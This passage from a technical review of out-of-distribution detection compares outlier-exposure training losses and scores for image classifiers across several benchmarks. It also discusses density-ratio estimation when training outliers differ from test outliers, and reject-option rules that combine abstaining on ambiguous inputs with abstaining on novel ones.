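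| Other fixed labels τₖ on outliers | η pₖ + (1 − η) τₖ | MSP | No | Yes |
| High entropy on outliers | No simple formula | MSP | No | Yes |
| Squared hinge on energy | E = η m_in + (1 − η) m_out | −E | Yes, where 0 < η < 1 | No |
| Logistic loss on energy | φ(E) = log λ − log L | −φ(E) | Yes | No |
| Logistic loss on energy | As above | −E | Only if φ is strictly increasing | Not if φ is strictly increasing |
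| Pairwise hinge on energy | Fixes energy differences at most | −E | Not always | No λ in the loss |

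## Do methods that agree in theory perform alike

Two losses with equivalent optima are guaranteed to rank inputs alike only with unlimited data and an unrestricted network. Density models and discriminators trained against uniform noise also have equivalent optima, but they disagreed strongly on real photographs. Finding out whether the outlier losses agree more closely requires training them under identical conditions and comparing the results.

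### One network, one schedule, several losses

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran this comparison to test their derivations. They trained a Wide ResNet, a standard image network, for 100 epochs with each loss, using the same learning-rate schedule and image augmentation and setting λ to 1. The inliers were CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The surrogate outliers were about nine million OpenImages photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

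The three main methods compared were uniform labels, a background class, and a discriminator that shares its network with a classifier. A background-class model or a shared discriminator can produce s1, s2 and s3 from the same trained weights, so the comparison can separate the effect of the score from the effect of the loss. By contrast, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026), which tests four losses that use no outliers, gives each loss its own score and warns that its results describe pairs of loss and score, not the losses alone.

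Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 Million Tiny Images as the surrogates for both CIFAR sets, and with nine broad animal classes from ImageNet as inliers and the rest of ImageNet as surrogates. That makes five pairings in total. Averaged over them, a plain classifier scored by its MSP had a false positive rate of 60.83% at 95% TPR. The table gives the rates, in per cent, for the models trained with outliers. The last two columns are means and standard deviations over five training runs with OpenImages as the surrogates.

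| Training | Score | All five pairings | CIFAR-10, five runs | CIFAR-100, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform labels | s3 | 19.53 | 15.49 ± 0.32 | 35.16 ± 0.80 |
| Background class | s1 | 19.29 | 19.18 ± 0.32 | 31.12 ± 0.41 |
| Background class | s2 | 19.58 | 15.96 ± 0.63 | 35.54 ± 2.12 |
| Background class | s3 | 19.62 | 15.99 ± 0.63 | 35.64 ± 2.16 |
| Shared discriminator | s1 | 18.89 | 20.45 ± 0.49 | 32.16 ± 0.22 |
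| Shared discriminator | s2 | 18.35 | 16.28 ± 0.39 | 33.13 ± 0.59 |
| Shared discriminator | s3 | 18.38 | 16.35 ± 0.41 | 33.18 ± 0.59 |

The overall averages span only 1.27 percentage points, and Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that the differences are minor and that no method is clearly best. This seems right for the losses, but the overall average hides differences between the scores. Switching the background-class networks from s2 to s1 makes them 3.2 points worse on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 points better on CIFAR-100. These changes are well outside the variation between runs, but they roughly cancel in the average.

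The CIFAR-10 results group by score. All three losses are between 15.5% and 16.4% when scored by s3, while both models scored by s1 are at 19% or above. On CIFAR-100 the grouping is looser. The two s1 results are the lowest, but the shared discriminator is only about one point worse under s2 and s3, so those results are closer to the s1 results than to those of the other two models. Still, in both columns, methods with the same implicit score stay within 2.5 points of each other, roughly as the theory predicts. The theory doesn't predict the gap between s1 and the others, because the test outliers in these averages come from different datasets than the surrogates.

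Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested the squared-hinge energy loss, whose optimum is equivalent to s1. Its mean false positive rate was 18.59% on CIFAR-10, in line with the other s1 results, but 35.91% on CIFAR-100, about four points worse than the others. The comparison is less fair because they fine-tuned a plain classifier for ten epochs instead of training from scratch. The fine-tuned model was also less accurate on CIFAR-100, at 73.47% against about 77% for the others. With Tiny Images as surrogates, they used the energy models published by Liu and colleagues, and the rates were close to the rest, at 9.01% on CIFAR-10 and 32.95% on CIFAR-100.

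### Are the benchmarks too easy?

The losses may look alike partly because some of the tests are too easy to show a difference. The CIFAR-10 results are averages over seven outlier sets, and every method in the table accepts less than 0.5% of the images in three of them (pictures of classrooms and two kinds of artificial noise). Including these three near-zero rates shrinks the differences between the methods' averages.

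Without these three sets, the five-run means averaged over the remaining four give rates under s3 of 27.1% for uniform labels, 27.9% for the background class and 28.6% for the shared discriminator. Under s1 the rates are 33.6% and 35.8%. The gap between the scores roughly doubles, to between five and nine points, but the three losses still differ by at most 1.5 points under s3. The easy sets therefore hide differences between scores more than between losses.

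The CIFAR sets are also too easy because nothing in them resembles the common side of the euro coin, so the experiments barely test the case in which uniform labels should fail. If every inlier's class were certain, the largest class posterior would be 1 for all of them, and at the optimum s2 would equal s1 and s3 would be an increasing function of s1. The three scores could then differ only on inputs that never occurred among the inliers. Most CIFAR-10 photographs have a nearly certain class, since classifiers label 95% of them correctly, and this is probably why s2 and s3 differ by at most 0.1 points when computed from the same networks.

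### Sharing the network

Whether the classifier and discriminator share a network matters more than the choice between these losses. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the two separately, combined them through s3, and compared the result with the shared model. The table gives mean false positive rates in per cent, from single runs with OpenImages as the surrogate data.

| Classifier | Discriminator | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
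|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Separate | s1 | 23.49 | 32.50 |
| None | Shared | s1 | 19.56 | 31.86 |
| Separate | Separate | s3 | 21.40 | 41.94 |
| Shared | Shared | s3 | 16.06 | 33.06 |
| Separate | Shared | s3 | 15.96 | 33.38 |

Sharing improves the combined score by 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.9 on CIFAR-100. The usual explanation is that features that help distinguish cats from dogs also help distinguish both from everything else. Sharing also helps the classifier detect outliers, even though its part of the loss contains none. Over the five pairings, its MSP has a mean false positive rate of 34.93%, compared with 60.83% for a plain classifier.

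The last row pairs a plain classifier with a discriminator from a shared network. Although the two share nothing with each other, the pair does about as well as the fully shared model. The shared model's advantage under s3 therefore comes almost entirely from its discriminator. But on CIFAR-100, the separate discriminator is nearly as good on its own, at 32.50% against 31.86%. Why does it do so much worse when combined with the same plain classifier?

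A likely reason is that s1 depends only on the order of the discriminator's outputs, whereas s3 depends on their values. Suppose a discriminator outputs 0.99999 for inliers and 0.999 for some kind of outlier. A threshold between the two separates them perfectly. But s3 multiplies the discriminator's output by the classifier's margin over 1/K, and a difference of 0.1% is too small to matter, so the classifier's confidence determines the ranking. The results on house numbers fit this account. The separate discriminator alone accepts 14.28% of them, the plain classifier alone accepts 75.50%, and the two combined accept 69.44%.

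If this is the cause, the correction for λ described earlier should help without retraining. Multiplying λ by 1,000 turns 0.99999 and 0.999 into about 0.99 and 0.50, a difference large enough to affect s3.

### Labels for one inlier in ten

Bitterwolf and colleagues also kept the class labels of only 10% of the inliers. Outlier exposure with uniform labels could then train on just those labelled inliers, while the shared model trained its discriminator on all of them. Both trained for 1,000 passes over the labelled images. The false positive rates, with OpenImages as the surrogates, were:

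| Model | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform labels | s3 | 86.41 | 80.40 |
| Shared discriminator | s1 | 28.43 | 54.92 |
| Shared discriminator | s2 | 29.70 | 70.77 |
| Shared discriminator | s3 | 30.33 | 70.96 |

The shared model also classified CIFAR-10 more accurately, at 86.65% against 72.53%. Because the discriminator had ten times as many inliers to learn from, this shows a practical benefit of a loss that can use unlabelled inliers, but not that the discriminator's loss is better in itself.

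The CIFAR-100 column also shows the scores performing differently. With so few labels, the classifier's accuracy is only 51.74%, and including its confidence in the score lowers the result by 16 points. Errors in such poor class probabilities affect s2 and s3 but not s1.

### What moves the results more than the loss

These experiments suggest that the choice of loss matters less than how well the network estimates the two quantities, which features it has, and which outliers it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, training on outliers lowers the false positive rate by more than 30 points, and sharing the network lowers it by about five. The choice between s1 and s2 changes the rate by three or four points, and the choice of loss under a fixed score changes it by about one.

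The choice of λ can matter more than the choice of loss. With uniform labels on CIFAR-100, raising λ from 0.1 to 2 lowered the mean rate from 52.35% to 33.25%. With the shared discriminator under s3, the rate was 58.54% at λ = 0.1, 41.34% at 0.25, 49.63% at 0.5 and 33.06% at 1. These are single runs, and the jumps come largely from the two noise sets. Still, tuning λ for a new method but not for its competitors could easily produce a large but meaningless improvement.

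Small details of data preparation can hurt performance just as much. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that when the surrogate outliers were shrunk with a different interpolation method from the inliers, the discriminator reached 100% training accuracy, and the uniform-label and background-class methods reached an outlier loss near zero. The networks had learned to recognise the resizing method, and none of this training performance carried over to the test outliers.

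### The same question on a newer benchmark

Wan and colleagues compared their method, AOE, with five others on OpenOOD v1.5, using a ResNet-18 and several runs per method. OCL puts outliers in an extra class. The other four give outliers uniform labels but differ in how they produce them. Standard outlier exposure uses the surrogate outliers unchanged, DOE transforms them to make them harder, DAL searches near them for the worst case, and MixOE blends them with inliers. The table shows each method's false positive rate, in per cent, averaged over near and far outliers.

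| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, MSP | 39.9 | 56.8 | 45.1 |
| Uniform labels | 16.5 | 42.8 | 43.9 |
| Extra outlier class | 18.5 | 40.8 | 43.0 |
| DOE | 18.0 | 41.6 | 45.9 |
| DAL | 21.2 | 41.3 | 43.8 |
| MixOE | 42.6 | 59.6 | 49.0 |
| AOE | 14.0 | 38.1 | 42.0 |

Replacing uniform labels with an extra class raises or lowers the rate by about two points or less. So the two methods still perform similarly when a different research group tests them with a different network and set of surrogates. By contrast, blending the images makes MixOE perform worse than a classifier trained without outliers.

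On ImageNet-200, where the surrogates are the other 800 ImageNet classes, the methods perform similarly because none of them helps much. T2FNorm, a training method that uses no outliers, reached 40.5%, better than every method in the table. The agreement between the losses here is therefore only weak evidence about whether they estimate the same thing well.

The choice of network again mattered more than the choice of loss. On CIFAR-100's far outliers, training with uniform labels gave a false positive rate of 54.82% with ResNet-18, 52.34% with DenseNet and 36.30% with a Wide ResNet. AOE's advantage over uniform labels was 8.7 points with ResNet-18 but only 1.3 with the Wide ResNet. The choice of score also mattered. When Wan and colleagues applied RankFeat, a score designed for ordinary classifiers, to the ResNet-18 trained with uniform labels, its false positive rate on the far outliers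 was 90.43%. The energy score's rate was 50.59%, somewhat lower than the MSP's, even though the uniform-label loss leaves the energy undetermined.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) applies 21 detection methods to classifiers trained in different ways and similarly finds that how well a method works depends on the training recipe. A method that is stable on near outliers may be unreliable on other kinds.

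### A method that pulls ahead

The clearest exception so far is RecOE, which Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare with earlier outlier losses. The losses discussed up to this point act on the network's outputs. RecOE works on the features in the layer below:

1. It scales each feature vector to length 1 and subtracts a running average, one average for inliers and another for surrogate outliers.
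2. It learns two low-dimensional subspaces of the feature space, one that reconstructs inliers well and one that reconstructs surrogate outliers well.
3. It scores an input by its squared reconstruction error in the outlier subspace minus that in the inlier subspace.

This score is related to the earlier theory. If each group's features were Gaussian, with a very wide spread within the group's own subspace and the same narrow spread in every other direction, the difference in reconstruction errors would be approximately the log density ratio of the features, up to scale and a constant.

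On CIFAR-10, with a Wide ResNet fine-tuned for ten epochs, the mean false positive rate was 13.76% for uniform labels, 18.15% for the energy loss and 4.36% for RecOE. On ImageNet-1K, with a pretrained ResNet-50, the rates were 61.94%, 66.94% and 36.32%. These gaps are far larger than any Bitterwolf and colleagues found between losses.

A better population optimum can't explain the ImageNet result. RecOE's loss includes a hinge term that becomes zero once an input's reconstruction error in the wrong subspace exceeds a margin, which is listed as 5 for ImageNet. The error vector is a vector of length 1 minus an average of such vectors, so its length is at most 2, the squared error is at most 4, and the hinge term never reaches zero. Apart from a small penalty for overlapping subspaces, the loss is then a constant minus the score for an inlier and a constant plus the score for an outlier. With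 an unrestricted model and a bounded score, the best solution gives the highest possible score wherever inliers are more heavily weighted and the lowest everywhere else. This creates ties, as the ordinary hinge loss does, so RecOE's optimum ranks inputs worse than the energy loss's optimum, even though RecOE performs 30 points better on ImageNet.

The features are a more plausible explanation. When Shen and colleagues froze the pretrained network and learned only the two subspaces, the rate was 46.78%, 15 points better than fine-tuning the whole network with uniform labels. The best method that used no outliers also measured reconstruction errors of features, and its rate was 48.60%. The outlier subspace contributes little, since a version with only the inlier subspace reached 38.18%.

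The size of RecOE's lead is uncertain. Shen and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 results for uniform labels and energy from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods. When they drew both inliers and surrogates from ImageNet-1K, RecOE had a lower false positive rate than uniform labels (63.57% against 69.17%) but a worse AUROC (80.78% against 85.78%), so part of its advantage may depend on which surrogates it gets.

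There is less evidence for vision-language models such as CLIP, which match images with text descriptions. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, reports that among detectors built on ordinary image networks, those trained with outliers generally do better than those trained without them, but are sensitive to the choice of outliers. This comparison does not cover different outlier losses, so it leaves open whether the choice of loss matters for CLIP.

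### Small datasets and other kinds of data

The methods no longer perform alike in Shah's experiments on apple leaves. Shah started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and compared three losses using the same 1,600 surrogate outliers. Averaged over cars, textures and flowers, the false positive rate was 98.1% for the plain classifier, 55.8% for uniform labels, 25.0% for the energy loss and 0.03% for an extra outlier class.

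Shah treats the extra class as an approximate upper bound because it uses labelled outliers. But training with the other two losses also used labels for which images were outliers. The population optima do not explain the result either. Shah trained each output of the extra-class model with its own yes-or-no target, so the outlier output is a binary discriminator, and its optimum is equivalent to that of the energy loss.

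The training procedures differed, however. The extra-class model started from the ImageNet weights, whereas the uniform-label and energy models started from the finished leaf classifier and used a lower learning rate for stability. When Shah tried training with uniform labels without starting from the leaf classifier, it did not converge stably. The separate yes-or-no outputs may also have helped, since they raised the average AUROC from 55.7% to 79.6% without any outliers in training. Because of these differences, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the loss.

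It does show that losses with equivalent optima can perform very differently when data are scarce. The skin-disease study described at the start, which also had few training outliers, found a smaller difference in the same direction. Bitterwolf and colleagues had nearly nine million surrogates, which is much closer to the unlimited data that the derivations assume. In Shah's plain leaf classifier, the MSP did worse than chance against flowers, but the distance to the five nearest training images in feature space reached an AUROC of 81%. After energy fine-tuning, the energy reached 95% and the feature distance 98%. This suggests that the network already contained much of the information needed, and that the loss mostly determined how much of it reached the output.

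*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) sets out a protocol for comparing methods more fairly on time series. Methods tested on near outliers must train on far ones, and vice versa, so no method can score well by memorising the kind of outlier it is tested on. Because the two groups differ in size, the same losses can also be compared with few surrogates and with many.

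## When training outliers differ from test outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a background-class model on CIFAR-10 with OpenImages photographs as surrogate outliers. With s1 as the score and a threshold that accepts 95% of inliers, the model accepts 0.05% of held-out OpenImages photographs but 72.00% of CIFAR-100 images. The population optimum explains only the first figure, because the loss contains no term for CIFAR-100.

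### The ratio to the wrong outliers

Let p(x|sur) be the distribution of the surrogates and p(x|test) that of the outliers that arrive after deployment. At its optimum, a discriminator ranks inputs by L_sur(x) = p(x|in) / p(x|sur). The best score for the test outliers is

L_test(x) = p(x|in) / p(x|test) = L_sur(x) · p(x|sur) / p(x|test).

L_sur and L_test give the same ranking if L_test is a strictly increasing function of L_sur, even when the surrogates differ from the test outliers. For example, if the inliers follow N(0,1) and the surrogates follow N(4,1), then log L_sur = 8 − 4x. If the test outliers follow N(2,1), then log L_test = 2 − 2x, and the ranking is the same, although these outliers are much harder to detect than the surrogates. If the test outliers follow N(−2,1), then log L_test = 2 + 2x, and the ranking is reversed. The discriminator's AUROC is then 8%, while the best score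 would reach 92%.

So harder outliers are not a problem in themselves. The ranking stays the same if the test outliers are surrogates with some inlier-like inputs mixed in, by the same algebra as for wild data. It also stays the same if p(x|test) is proportional to p(x|in)^a · p(x|sur)^(1−a) for some a between 0 and 1, because L_test is then proportional to L_sur^(1−a). The N(2,1) case is an example, with a = ½. Problems arise when test outliers differ from inliers in ways that the surrogates don't.

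This probably explains the CIFAR-100 result. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so any feature that distinguishes that collection from OpenImages makes a CIFAR-100 image look like an inlier. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used Tiny Images instead of OpenImages as the surrogates, the background-class model accepted only 24.75% of CIFAR-100 images, though the image augmentation also differed and Tiny Images may contain more pictures like those in CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the inliers and OpenImages as the surrogates, a discriminator trained without a classifier had an AUROC of 50.06% on CIFAR-10 images, about the same as guessing.

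### Inputs that neither distribution produces

The inlier posterior is undefined for inputs with zero density under both the inlier and surrogate distributions. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) prove in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* that a classifier trained with cross-entropy recovers density ratios wherever the mixture of its training distributions has positive density. Elsewhere, the loss does not constrain the score, which depends on the architecture and the course of training.

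A network's confidence far from the training data can sometimes be derived from its architecture. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) does this for ReLU networks, whose units output either zero or a positive linear response. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant. As α grows, a scaled input αx eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes at a constant rate. The fastest-growing logit's lead over the others then grows without bound, so the largest softmax probability approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction of x, provided no two classes have identical weights in that region.

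The same argument applies to a discriminator with a single logit. For large enough α, the logit is a straight line in α, so unless its slope is zero, the predicted probability that the input is an inlier approaches 0 or 1 as α grows. No training data determines the sign of the slope, so the limit could be either one.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. It does show that ordinary networks have no built-in tendency to become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Radial basis function networks, which add up bumps centred on the training points, do have this tendency, because the bumps fade with distance and the class probabilities return to roughly 1/K.

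Hölle and colleagues tried to make a discriminator's predictions similarly cautious. To illustrate what they call overconfidence, they train a small network with cross-entropy on a million samples, with inliers from N(−0.4, 1) and surrogate outliers from N(0.4, 1). The network becomes more confident as x moves away from zero, even where there are almost no data. This confidence is correct for these two distributions, since the true outlier probability at x = 6 is 0.992. It is a mistake only if an input at 6 might come from a third distribution.

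Their replacement estimates two positive amounts of evidence, e_in for an inlier and e_out for an outlier, and scores the input by (e_in + 1)/(e_out + 1). An extra penalty discourages evidence for the wrong answer. Where training data are sparse, both amounts shrink and the score moves towards 1. The penalty shifts the optimum away from the exact inlier-to-surrogate ratio, which is a reasonable trade-off if the surrogates are only stand-ins for the test outliers. Across five road-scene benchmarks, with thresholds that caught 95% of unknown-object pixels, the average share of known pixels wrongly flagged fell from 4.41% to 2.50%. The largest improvement, from 6.63% to 1.20%, was on a benchmark of boxes, pallets and other obstacles, which differ substantially from the objects pasted into the training images.

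### When the surrogates are too easy to separate

Even where the loss determines the ratio, training may not find it. Suppose λ = 1 and an inlier has L_sur = 10⁹. The optimal discriminator output is then 1 − 10⁻⁹. An output of 0.999 implies a ratio of 999, which is about a million times too low, but it adds only 0.001 to the loss. The gradient with respect to the logit is also only 0.001, so the discriminator has saturated and training barely corrects the error.

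Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. It appeared in their experiments when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions exceeded about 20 nats, meaning the log density ratio averaged more than 20 over the first distribution. A log ratio of 20 corresponds to a ratio of nearly 500 million.

They reproduced it with one very narrow Gaussian, one broad one and a one-parameter model that could represent the true ratio exactly. With 10,000 samples, the parameter that minimised the loss was far from the right value. Increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly. The divergence of the narrow Gaussian from the broad one is only about 13 nats here, so 20 is not a sharp limit. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) shows a related effect in ten dimensions, where the loss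 curve flattens around its minimum as the two distributions move apart.

Saturation is mostly harmless when the test outliers resemble the surrogates, because detection needs only the right ranking, but it can matter a great deal for other outliers. Suppose the inliers come from a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, and the surrogates from the same Gaussian shifted 20 units to the right. The ideal score depends only on the horizontal coordinate. A score tilted by 60 degrees still separates the two groups with an error rate of about 3 in 10 million, so the tilt is hard to detect from a realistic training set. But if the test outliers are shifted by only 3 units, the ideal score has an AUROC of 98%, and the tilted score has 86%.

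### Estimating the ratio in smaller steps

Rhodes and colleagues make the task harder in order to make the estimate better:

1. They pair samples from the two distributions at random and blend each pair in gradually changing proportions. This gives a chain of intermediate sets leading from p₀ to p_m.
2. They train a discriminator between each set and the next. Neighbouring sets overlap, so none of these discriminators saturates easily.
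3. They multiply the estimated ratios, since p₀/p_m = (p₀/p₁) · (p₁/p₂) · … · (p_(m−1)/p_m).

MixOE also blends inliers with outliers, but it gives each blend an assumed label. In the telescoping method, a discriminator only has to learn which of two neighbouring sets a blend came from, so the product is still the true ratio at the optimum.

The method creates its own mismatch, because each discriminator trains on two neighbouring sets, but at test time all of them score the same input, which may be far from most of those sets. Rhodes and colleagues noticed the mismatch but found it harmless in their experiments, perhaps because the discriminators shared most of their parameters. Srivastava and colleagues found that it caused errors in a test with two narrow Gaussians centred at −1 and 1 and three intermediate sets. Every discriminator was accurate on its own training data, but the product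 was wrong on samples from the original Gaussians.

Their alternative trains one classifier to distinguish the two original distributions and some auxiliary ones that overlap with both. At the optimum, the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two original distributions is their log density ratio, wherever any of the distributions has mass. In their example, one broad auxiliary distribution was enough to cover the gap. In outlier detection, this method would determine the score for more inputs, but the score would still be the ratio to the surrogate outliers.

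The one-step estimator that Chen and colleagues published in April 2026 replaces the chain with a continuous path of distributions p_t. The path runs from the surrogates at t = 0 to the inliers at t = 1, so

log L_sur(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂ₜ log p_t(x) dt.

Earlier methods train a network to estimate the integrand and then evaluate the network at many values of t. The one-step method writes the integrand as a sum of terms h_k(x) · g_k(t), where the g_k are fixed functions with known integrals. The network outputs the h_k(x) in a single evaluation, and their sum, weighted by the integrals of the g_k, gives the log ratio.

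Chen and colleagues trained the one-step method on raw pixels, without class labels, using 300,000 Tiny Images as surrogates. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers, its AUROC was 0.86 on near outliers and 0.92 on far ones. Estimators that compare inliers and surrogates directly, including an ordinary logistic discriminator, reached only 0.53 or 0.54 on near outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the inliers, the one-step method's AUROC on near outliers was 0.61. An earlier path-based method did equally well on this test but took more than seven times as long to score the images.

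The large gap on CIFAR-10 fits the saturation account, but the direct estimators may also have trained poorly. The logistic discriminator's average AUROC was below 0.60, even with house numbers and handwritten digits included. Bitterwolf and colleagues' label-free discriminator, trained with different surrogates, reached 96.42% on house numbers.

Sharing a network with a classifier may help more than improving the ratio estimator. With Tiny Images as the surrogates, the shared discriminator of Bitterwolf and colleagues separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 94.75%, and it reached 76.56% with the two datasets swapped. These results are only roughly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, who used fewer surrogates and also counted Tiny ImageNet among the near outliers.

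### Class information as a hedge

Class labels can also affect detection through the score. The table gives the percentage of outliers that the background-class models trained on OpenImages accept at thresholds that accept 95% of inliers.

| Inliers | Outliers | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Held-out OpenImages | 0.05 | 1.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 2.36 | 7.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 56.41 | 44.57 |
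| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 72.00 | 55.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 11.58 | 37.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 93.94 | 84.50 |

Replacing s1 with s2 improves the detector where s1 fails but makes it worse where s1 already works well, which is why the average results in the previous section looked so similar. A plain CIFAR-10 classifier scored by its MSP accepts 60.43% of CIFAR-100 images, which is already better than s1, and the combined score is better than either. But with Tiny Images as the surrogates, s1 and s2 accept 24.75% and 24.13% of CIFAR-100 images, so class information adds almost nothing once the surrogates suit the test outliers.

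To see what s2 assumes, one can ask which test outliers would make it optimal. As before, m(x) is the largest class posterior. Setting L_test proportional to s2 gives

p(x|test) ∝ p(x|in) / s2(x) = ( p(x|in) + λ p(x|sur) ) / m(x).

The same calculation for s1 gives this expression without the division by m(x). Using s2 therefore amounts to expecting a larger share of outliers to have ambiguous classes than using s1 does. In the four-input example at λ = 1, B and D, whose classes are ambiguous, make up 50% of the outliers implied by s1 and 70% of those implied by s2. Other outlier distributions would also make s2 optimal, since rescaling a score changes the outlier distribution it implies. But under any of them, if two inputs have the same s1, the one with the less certain class is more likely to be an outlier.

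This assumption is plausible for many unseen classes, because an animal that is neither a cat nor a dog may have some features of each. It fails for outliers that look like a perfect example of one class. In the coin example with 20 countries, a counterfeiter might copy the national side of one country's coin. The classifier would then give that country a probability of 1. If the metal is wrong, the discriminator might give the counterfeit an inlier probability of 0.10, against 1 for every genuine coin. Then s2 is 0.10 for the counterfeit but 0.05 for the common side of a genuine coin. The AUROC of s2 is 50%, while s1 separates the counterfeits perfectly.

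The theorem of Hein and colleagues describes another failure, in which a classifier is nearly certain far from its training data. In that region m(x) is close to 1, so s2 is almost the same as s1. If the discriminator is also wrong there, class information does not correct the error.

### Training on house numbers alone

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested a deliberately poor surrogate set by training CIFAR-10 networks with house numbers as the only outliers. Both s1 detectors separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 perfectly. The table shows how the networks did on other photographs, averaged over classrooms, CIFAR-100, Tiny Images, OpenImages and celebrity faces. (The original tables print the plain classifier's results under the wrong column headings, which the averages here correct.)

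| Training | Score | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | MSP | 65.3 | 86.0 |
| Uniform labels | s3 | 62.6 | 87.2 |
| Background class | s1 | 55.9 | 85.4 |
| Background class | s2 | 64.7 | 87.7 |
| Shared discriminator | s1 | 81.0 | 54.4 |
| Shared discriminator | s2 | 63.4 | 86.5 |

The shared discriminator's s1 contains almost no useful information about these photographs. On classrooms its AUROC is 37.27%, well below chance. Including the classifier's confidence brings the result back to about the level of the plain classifier. As one would expect from a hedge, this prevents very poor detection, but training on house numbers gained very little.

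The two s1 rows also differ greatly, although both networks have the same population optimum. That optimum determines s1 only on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, so the networks can score other inputs differently. The background-class model probably does better because its discriminator logit includes the logits of the ten inlier classes. An input with no high class logit then tends to get a low s1, even if it looks nothing like a house number. At the strict threshold, this model's s1 works better than s2, so class information can help through the architecture as well as through the score.

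The same pattern appears with CIFAR-100 as the inliers and CIFAR-10 as the test outliers. The shared discriminator's AUROC is 49.00% under s1 and 75.59% under s2, compared with 75.33% for the plain classifier.

### Choosing the surrogates

A good surrogate set should contain a wide variety of inputs that a camera might plausibly record. Covering the whole input space in theory is not enough, because uniform noise does that and discriminators trained against it still fail.

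Training a classifier to be unsure about some noise images does not reliably make it unsure about others. Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to be unsure about smoothed noise images, but the classifiers were still highly confident about slightly altered versions of them. They had to search around each noise image for the most confidently classified neighbour and train on that instead. The variety of training outliers matters more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues report that outlier exposure needs only a small fraction of the 80 million Tiny Images.

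The surrogates should also have no trivial feature that identifies them as surrogates, like the resizing artefacts described in the previous section. Such a feature makes the two supports disjoint, however varied the images are. Preparing both sets in the same way removes some of these features, but differences in how people chose or framed the photographs can remain.

Finally, the surrogates should resemble the outliers the engineer expects. Closeness to the inliers is not enough. In the Gaussian example, moving the surrogates from N(4,1) to N(1,1) brings them closer to the inliers but still gives the wrong ranking for outliers at −2. Closeness helps when it forces the network to use features that will matter for the test outliers. Under s1, the background-class model trained against Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, accepted 25.19% of OpenImages photographs, while the one trained against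 OpenImages accepted 56.41% of Tiny Images.

Surrogates drawn from the same source as the inliers are also more likely to include some inliers, which can change the optimal ranking by s2 but not by s1. A more serious problem with Tiny Images is that its creators withdrew it after other researchers found offensive pictures in it. Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced it with OpenImages, which they found did not work quite as well for the CIFAR datasets.

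## Rejecting hard inputs and rejecting outliers need different scores

In the four-input example, a good detector accepts B, but the classifier's best label for B is wrong 60% of the time, so a doctor might prefer no answer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call abstaining on such inputs ambiguity rejection, and abstaining on inputs unlike the training data novelty rejection. More data doesn't always remove ambiguity, because the classes may overlap or the model may be unable to represent the true boundary between them. A filter that uses only the input, and not the classifier's output, is typically used only for novelty rejection.

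### Chow's rule

Chow's analysis of 1970 concerns a classifier that receives only inliers. Let a wrong label cost 1 and abstaining cost a. The best label for x is wrong with probability r(x) = 1 − max p(y|x,in), the conditional risk, so answering costs r(x) on average. The classifier should therefore abstain when

r(x) > a.

In the example, r is 0.05 for A and C and 0.60 for B and D, so Chow's rule rejects B and D for any a between these values. A threshold on the density ratio instead rejects D first and then C.

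| Rejected inputs | Inliers accepted | Wrong labels among accepted inliers | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 24.3% | 100% |
| B and D (Chow's rule) | 65% | 5.0% | 35% |
| C and D (density ratio) | 80% | 25.6% | 10% |

Rejecting C and D makes the classifier slightly less accurate than rejecting nothing, because it almost always labels inlier Cs correctly. Chow's rule accepts every C, even though C is twice as common among outliers as among inliers.

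Instead of setting a penalty for abstaining, a user can ask for the lowest error rate at a given coverage (the share of inliers the classifier answers), or for the highest coverage at a given error rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that a threshold on r(x) solves all three problems, with a random choice between answering and abstaining at the threshold where necessary. So if all inputs are inliers, every user can use the same ranking by r, just as every user who only wants to detect a known kind of outlier can use the same ranking by L.

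### The rule when both errors count

A deployed classifier usually faces both problems. The literature calls the task of rejecting outliers and likely errors together selective classification with out-of-distribution detection, or SCOD; "combined rejection" is a shorter name. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive its optimal rule from four costs:

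- 1 for giving an inlier the wrong label,
- a for rejecting an inlier,
- b for answering an outlier with any label,
- d for rejecting an outlier, which is less than b and may be zero.

As with the training losses, we can choose the best action at each x separately. Weighting each cost by how often it arises gives

- answering: p(in) p(x|in) r(x) + p(out) p(x|out) b,
- rejecting: p(in) p(x|in) a + p(out) p(x|out) d.

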